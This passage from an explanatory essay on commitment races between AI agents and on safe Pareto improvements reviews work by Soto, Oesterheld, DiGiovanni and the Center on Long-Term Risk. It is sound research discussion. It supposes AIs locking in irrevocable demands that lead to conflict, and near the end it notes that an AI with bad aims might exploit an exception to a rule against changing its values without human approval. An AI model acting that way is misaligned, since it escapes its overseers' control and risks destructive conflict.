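The agent therefore has to use its existing beliefs to decide which information its actions will depend on, and no single rule is right for all beliefs. In Anna and Ben's game of Chicken, for example, throwing out the wheel is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver has already done so is below one in ten. An agent that puts this chance at 5 per cent should commit at once, while one that puts it at 20 per cent should look at the other car first.

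Two agents that each put the chance at 5 per cent will both commit, and crash, though neither has reasoned badly from its own beliefs. They could have corrected those beliefs by learning more about each other, but each thought that learning more would weaken its position. Soto called these "trapped priors", and he worried most about AIs early in their development, when their beliefs about other agents may still be arbitrary.

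In his view, open-minded updatelessness is a way to explore which partial commitments look safest, given what people now know about game theory, and the trade-off remains. One defender of the approach replied that if an agent has specific reasons to think that staying open-minded will harm it, the theory can itself recommend stopping, and that without such reasons it would be arbitrary to assume harm.

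Soto didn't know whether training or competition would favour updateless agents. A commitment to aggression is a big bet on one's early beliefs, and he compared agents that make such bets to gamblers who try to maximise their average winnings and go broke, while more cautious gamblers survive. But agents that always adapt might lose most of their resources to exploiters. He gave a probability of under 50 per cent that most superintelligences will share one clearly specified degree of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races.

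### Can information harm a rational agent?

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in Soto's post, which had described an updateless agent as scared to learn anything more. He wrote that a rational agent should never be in that position, unless some perverse agent punishes it specifically for learning something, even though doing so harms the punisher. For an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. It may have to do something that looks bad in its actual situation, but it has no reason to stay ignorant.

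Soto agreed completely that an updateless agent can learn, and said he had perhaps caricatured such agents for lay readers. He located the problem in the agent's earlier decision about whether to let its future actions depend on what it learns. Agents with different beliefs will make that decision differently and may clash, which was also his objection to Yudkowsky's policy for the Ultimatum Game. He shared the intuition that an agent should follow the policy that looked best at the outset, but thought there were also reasons against doing so, because updateless agents may do worse on average in complicated environments.

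Yudkowsky's answer refutes the idea that knowledge itself is harmful. An agent that has settled on a good policy can learn everything about its opponents without weakening its position, and it can refuse unfair demands with some probability even after learning how firmly an opponent has committed to them. But the agent must settle on a good policy first, and Soto's two drivers settled on a bad one before they knew enough to see that it was bad.

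Other readers tried to narrow the problem. One proposed that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but always use what it calculates. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and the race would end "in a reasonable way". The reader accepted that such an agent would sometimes lose out. Soto thought the line between calculation and observation might not be sharp, and that other agents might still try to profit by committing before they had done the calculation. He would gladly wait if everyone else agreed to, but he didn't think such agreement very likely.

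Another reader couldn't see how updateless agents could race at all, because a decision procedure has only one output and an agent that calculates it is discovering what it was always going to do. Soto replied that the agents don't know the output in advance. An agent that is still reasoning may believe that acting aggressively makes the other agent more likely to give way, for instance because the other is simulating it. It may also believe that its own thinking can affect the other agent, and decide not to examine the other in case the other notices and becomes aggressive. One agent can therefore still go first, but it will have thought less about what to do.

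Another objection was that people were asking too much of decision theory, which works for a single agent but can't turn a game between several agents into a single-agent problem. Soto largely agreed. He had meant that no method works for every possible set of beliefs. He thought a method suited to the beliefs real AIs are likely to have might reduce the problem to almost nothing, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic. Unpublished work by another researcher, Diffractor, also gave some reason for optimism. It suggested that good updateless policies are not very hard to compute, assuming that little information is harmful for an agent to learn.

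Soto also suggested that if the people overseeing an early AI noticed it was about to make a naive commitment because it feared losing a race, they could first teach it things they were already fairly sure were safe to know. His example was safe Pareto improvements, the general form of Baumann's surrogate goals.

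## From winning the race to limiting the damage: safe Pareto improvements

Soto's example of something safe to teach a hasty AI came from research on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An SPI is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. SPIs aren't meant to identify the right commitment. Two AIs might still rush to bind themselves to incompatible demands, but the clash would do them much less harm.

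DiGiovanni argued for this approach in his exchange with Kokotajlo. Since a fair strategy may fail against agents already committed to something else, he thought people should mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, and make sure robust safeguards such as SPIs are in place before it is too late. Kokotajlo agreed that the choice of strategy should be put off.

### The same demands, a cheaper fight

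In Clifton's example, countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100, and war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. Suppose each country commits to a demand before it learns the other's, and they fight if the demands add up to more than 100.

If they have agreed beforehand to settle any clash with a simulated war, as in another of Clifton's examples, the simulated winner takes the whole territory, so A gets 60 on average and B gets 40. The table gives the average results for three pairs of demands, with A's first.

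| Demands | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | 55, 45 | 55, 45 |
| 70 and 45 | 50, 30 | 60, 40 |
| 90 and 90 | 50, 30 | 60, 40 |

Neither country is worse off in any row, so they don't need to know which row they will end up in or to agree on a fair division. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which go to war because they follow different bargaining solutions, could keep those solutions and still avoid most of the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) cites single combat, in which two champions fight on behalf of their armies, as a historical precedent.

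The example assumes that the agreement doesn't change what the countries demand, which is hard to ensure. Suppose A is sure that B would accept a demand for 55 but sees only a 10 per cent chance that B would accept 70. Without the agreement, A expects 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52 from demanding 70, so A asks for 55 and B gets 45. With the agreement, A expects 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 60 = 61 from demanding 70, so A asks for 70. B refuses, they simulate the war, and B gets 40 on average, 5 less than without the agreement. A takes the bigger risk because the agreement makes conflict less damaging. Insurers call this moral hazard, and much of the later work on SPIs is about how to prevent it.

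### Sending representatives

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, before Baumann wrote about them, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, both then at Duke University, developed a more general and formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021).

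Their main example is a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, where geologists have just found oil. Each country can demand the desert or hold back, with or without raising an army. The table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| | Bobbesia: army, demands | Bobbesia: army, holds back | Bobbesia: no army, demands | Bobbesia: no army, holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: army, demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
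| **Aliceland: army, holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: no army, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, holds back** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army and holding back is better than either unarmed option, whatever the other country does. So both countries will raise armies, and the four outcomes that remain form a game of Chicken in which war is the worst outcome for both.

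Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, whose choice it can't predict. Under the SPI, the parliaments order their commissions to consider only the two unarmed options, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same payoffs as the armed one, so they should play it the same way. If they would have sent two armies to claim the desert, they now send two leaders without armies, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −5. The payoffs of the other three outcomes don't change.

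Each parliament makes its order conditional on the other giving a matching one, and otherwise has its commission raise an army and demand the desert. Neither country then gains by withdrawing. If the commissions would have randomised, as in the symmetrical solution to Chicken, each would have demanded the desert one time in six, and the SPI would raise each country's average payoff from 0.83 to 1. The parliaments don't need to estimate this, because the SPI can't leave them worse off, whatever the commissions choose.

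The argument assumes that the players' representatives ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even for two players, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new options and decide together what each combination will mean.

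People may not behave as the second assumption requires. For example, a commission might demand the desert more boldly when sending a leader than when sending soldiers, whatever scores its parliament has assigned. The first assumption matters more here. Oesterheld and Conitzer noted that in most games it holds only if the representatives can't make binding commitments or appoint further representatives. Advanced AIs might be able to do both, and Kokotajlo's problem arises from that ability.

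Oesterheld later also pointed out that even if an SPI improves on a particular default, this doesn't show that the players should choose it over a very different strategy. For example, if Aliceland expects Bobbesia to back down, it may do better to order its commission to demand the desert with an army and announce this first.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) has since extended the method to games where the players can pay each other. One of its examples is a version of Chicken in which a driver scores 5 for winning, 1 for yielding, 3 if both swerve and −9 for a crash. If Anna and Ben each expect to win, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who yields, because the toss is worth only 3 on average.

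Instead, they write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them together, after agreeing on a result for each combination. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so winning still scores 5, yielding scores 3, both swerving scores 4 and a crash scores −2. The game has the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices, and neither ends up worse off, whichever of them was right about who would win. The money comes from Ben conceding outright, an option he would never normally take, which gives Anna 8 and him nothing. Anna then pays him part of her 8. If both write "dare", they still actually crash five times in twelve, because the result has to stay bad enough for them to treat the game as they did before.

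### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments have no beliefs about how likely each outcome is, whereas agents in a commitment race do, and commit early because of them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked when agents with such beliefs would each choose a safe Pareto improvement for themselves.

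In one of their examples, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first person 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives the first 1 and the second 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each person thinks the other will probably send a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but yields to any program that always insists on its own. Each then does best by sending a program that always insists, so they never meet. Like Kokotajlo's consequentialists, each has tried to bully an opponent they expected to yield.

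A renegotiation program adds a last step to whatever program a person would otherwise have sent:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it behaves as it would have without the extra step.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. If their proposals differ, they follow their original instructions.

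If both propose slot 3, they keep their stubborn demands but still get a meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that an agent never loses in expectation by adding this step, provided the agent is certain that others won't punish it for doing so.

The programs might still propose different improvements, which would bring back the original disagreement. To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of outcomes it accepts, and a fixed rule chooses from the outcomes in both sets. Each program's set can depend on the other program. They showed that, under further assumptions, no agent has a reason to avoid a program that guarantees it at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

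*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024), a plainer account of the same result, uses an example that shows how weak this guarantee is. Two countries can divide a territory worth 100 in any way, and a war would cost each of them 50. The worst efficient outcome for a country is that the other gets everything, leaving it with 0. The guarantee therefore ensures that each country gets at least 0 instead of −50, but not that it gets any of the territory.

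A more generous guarantee would change how the other side bargains. If Alice's program gave Bob 20 whenever talks failed, he would have a reason to turn down a division that gave him 10, whereas he still prefers the 10 if the program gives him 0.

But even the minimum can encourage Bob to hold out. Suppose that in the renegotiation he can propose an even split, which he is sure Alice will accept, or hold out for 80. If failure means war, holding out is better only if he thinks she is more than 77 per cent likely to agree. If he can always fall back on 0, the threshold drops to 62.5 per cent. Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw of this kind in the published argument, which assumed that Bob wouldn't respond to Alice's offer by bargaining harder. An update on the post suggests that Alice should offer the fallback only if Bob doesn't, and calls this fix promising but uncertain. In July 2026 the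 post's authors also weakened their claims about how plausible the assumptions are.

The theorem also assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, so neither can pick its own in response to the other's. It therefore applies to two AIs that have committed in ignorance of each other, as in Kokotajlo's worst cases, but not to an AI that hurries to announce its program so that the other will adapt.

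### Making a small overlap cheap

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* also proposes a way to limit the damage from a clash, but through the choice of punishment. In its example, two superintelligences divide a pie, and each commits to a share before looking at the other's commitment. If both ask for 49 per cent, there is no conflict. If both ask for 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51.

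Each side starts with half the pie and destroys a point of the other's share because the other has more than 49. Each is now two points short of its target, so it destroys another point of the other's share. This leaves both further short, and the punishments continue until each has 47 per cent. A two-point overlap has destroyed six points of the pie, which is wasteful but much less destructive than a war.

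The extra half-point punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could ask for 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other agent asked for only 30, and would otherwise still get the 49 that a modest demand would have brought.

The scheme protects agents only if their demands nearly match. If both asked for 60 per cent under the same rule, each would end up with 20. The author expected superintelligences to guess each other's demands well, and denied that they would have to hurry. In the author's view, an agent only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, and before it has used so much computing power that the other can no longer work out what it decided.

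The flaw that the author noticed a few days later concerns what the post calls a "rock", an agent that has irrevocably bound itself to an ultimatum. An agent could resolve to fight all rocks except those that bound themselves without knowing about this exception. The exception spares it some harmful fights, and nobody can become a rock in order to benefit from it. But if agents generally make this exception, those that bind themselves early, before learning about it, win, so the race starts again.

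Another reader replied that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the decision to become one, even though the rock can't respond. If unfair agents often turn themselves into rocks and hide where they came from, others will learn to refuse all rocks. The author thought this might be a better reason to expect fair outcomes, but had become less certain that commitment races end fairly.

### The 2026 agenda

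In April 2026 DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* set out a full research programme on SPIs for the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to the agenda, binding commitments would let AIs cooperate on condition that others do the same, but could also lock in demands that can't all be met. For example, two AIs might each build a successor that must demand 60 per cent of some resource. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may have locked in the demand before either finds out.

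Making each demand conditional doesn't necessarily help, because an exception that others can see invites them to demand more. This problem had already come up in the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 post.

SPIs appeal to CLR because they don't require agents to share an idea of fairness and they let each side keep the demands it would have made anyway. Changing those demands could be risky, since a more accommodating AI might invite exploitation and a more demanding one might cause wars. CLR expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but thinks the risk that they won't is high enough to justify working on SPIs.

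An agent might decline an SPI for three reasons:

- The other side may agree to the SPI but then bargain harder because conflict has become cheap, like country A when it raises its demand from 55 to 70.
- The other side may refuse the SPI and still bargain harder, perhaps because it treats any agent willing to use SPIs as an easy target.
- The two sides may insist on different SPIs.

An agent can deal with the first risk by agreeing to the SPI only if the other side would make the same demands without its agreement. CLR calls this participation independence. In the territory example, B would accept the simulated war only if A would ask for 55 either way. B therefore has to know what A would have demanded if B had not agreed, which may require a very exact reading of A's program. A surrogate goal might be easier to check, because B would only have to verify that A's goal had changed.

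Some researchers think a stricter condition, which CLR calls foreknowledge independence, is needed. Suppose an AI demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side accepts the SPI, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known beforehand that the other would refuse. It meets participation independence, but the prospect of an SPI has made it more aggressive towards agents that don't use SPIs, so conflict with them is more likely. CLR hasn't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

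The second risk is harder to remove, because a condition on those who take part doesn't restrain those who refuse. The 2024 theorem handles it by assuming that agents don't expect to be punished in this way. CLR defends the assumption by arguing that an agent that bargains harder would lose the fallback it was relying on. This argument fails if agents respond to rough categories, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all, rather than to the details of its program. According to CLR, a 2026 post gives signaling aggressiveness as another reason to opt out.

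### Acting before it is too late

SPIs are meant to reduce the harm done by hasty commitments, but they may themselves have to be adopted early. An AI that has already bound itself to a demand, with no provision for renegotiating, may be unable to adopt one. The order also matters for surrogate goals. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands dislikes the threats it may provoke, so it has a reason to moderate its demands. If it chooses its demands first, knowing that any threats will later target a goal it doesn't yet care about, it has much less reason to do so.

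Other agents would lose little if an AI adopted such a safeguard early, whereas an early demand for 60 per cent would leave them with less. But if early announcements affect how others bargain, agents could end up competing over when to adopt SPIs too. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study this, since the 2024 theorem assumed independent choices. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without that assumption, but the center hasn't checked this precisely.

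People might also rule out SPIs by accident. Suppose developers guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. Developers would have to word it carefully, since an AI with bad aims might try to exploit it.

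CLR plans to test whether current models already reason in ways that would rule out SPIs, for example by recommending irreversible commitments without looking for safer ones, misunderstanding what an SPI is, or committing to something important before gathering information they could easily get. The tests would progress from conversations to negotiations in which AI agents instruct other agents. When it published the agenda, CLR had only a preliminary example, and said that, in its experience, models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs. It expected them to improve, perhaps quickly, and was preparing to hand over some of the research to them.

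The agenda uses the phrase "commitment race" only in passing, to describe something that a checklist for developers probably couldn't prevent. CLR hopes at most to ensure that AIs caught in a race have a way to limit the damage.

DiGiovanni returned to the race itself in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026). He divided an interaction between two AIs into the periods before and after each learns which program the other has committed to. In the first period, an AI can bind itself to limits on its program, open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments, or keep preparing. It doesn't have to commit to everything at once. For example, it might hand its future bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal and let the successor decide what to demand. DiGiovanni also dropped the usual assumption that the agents end up in an equilibrium, because they may be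 badly wrong about each other.

In DiGiovanni's model, an AI may have a good reason to refuse information. Suppose Alice has worked out a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, hoping she will hear of it and adapt. She can discourage him by refusing information until her own commitment is ready. DiGiovanni warned that this is risky because Bob might do the same. Each would then commit without knowing what the other had done, and if their demands clashed, the damage would depend on whether both had provided for a less harmful way to settle the conflict.
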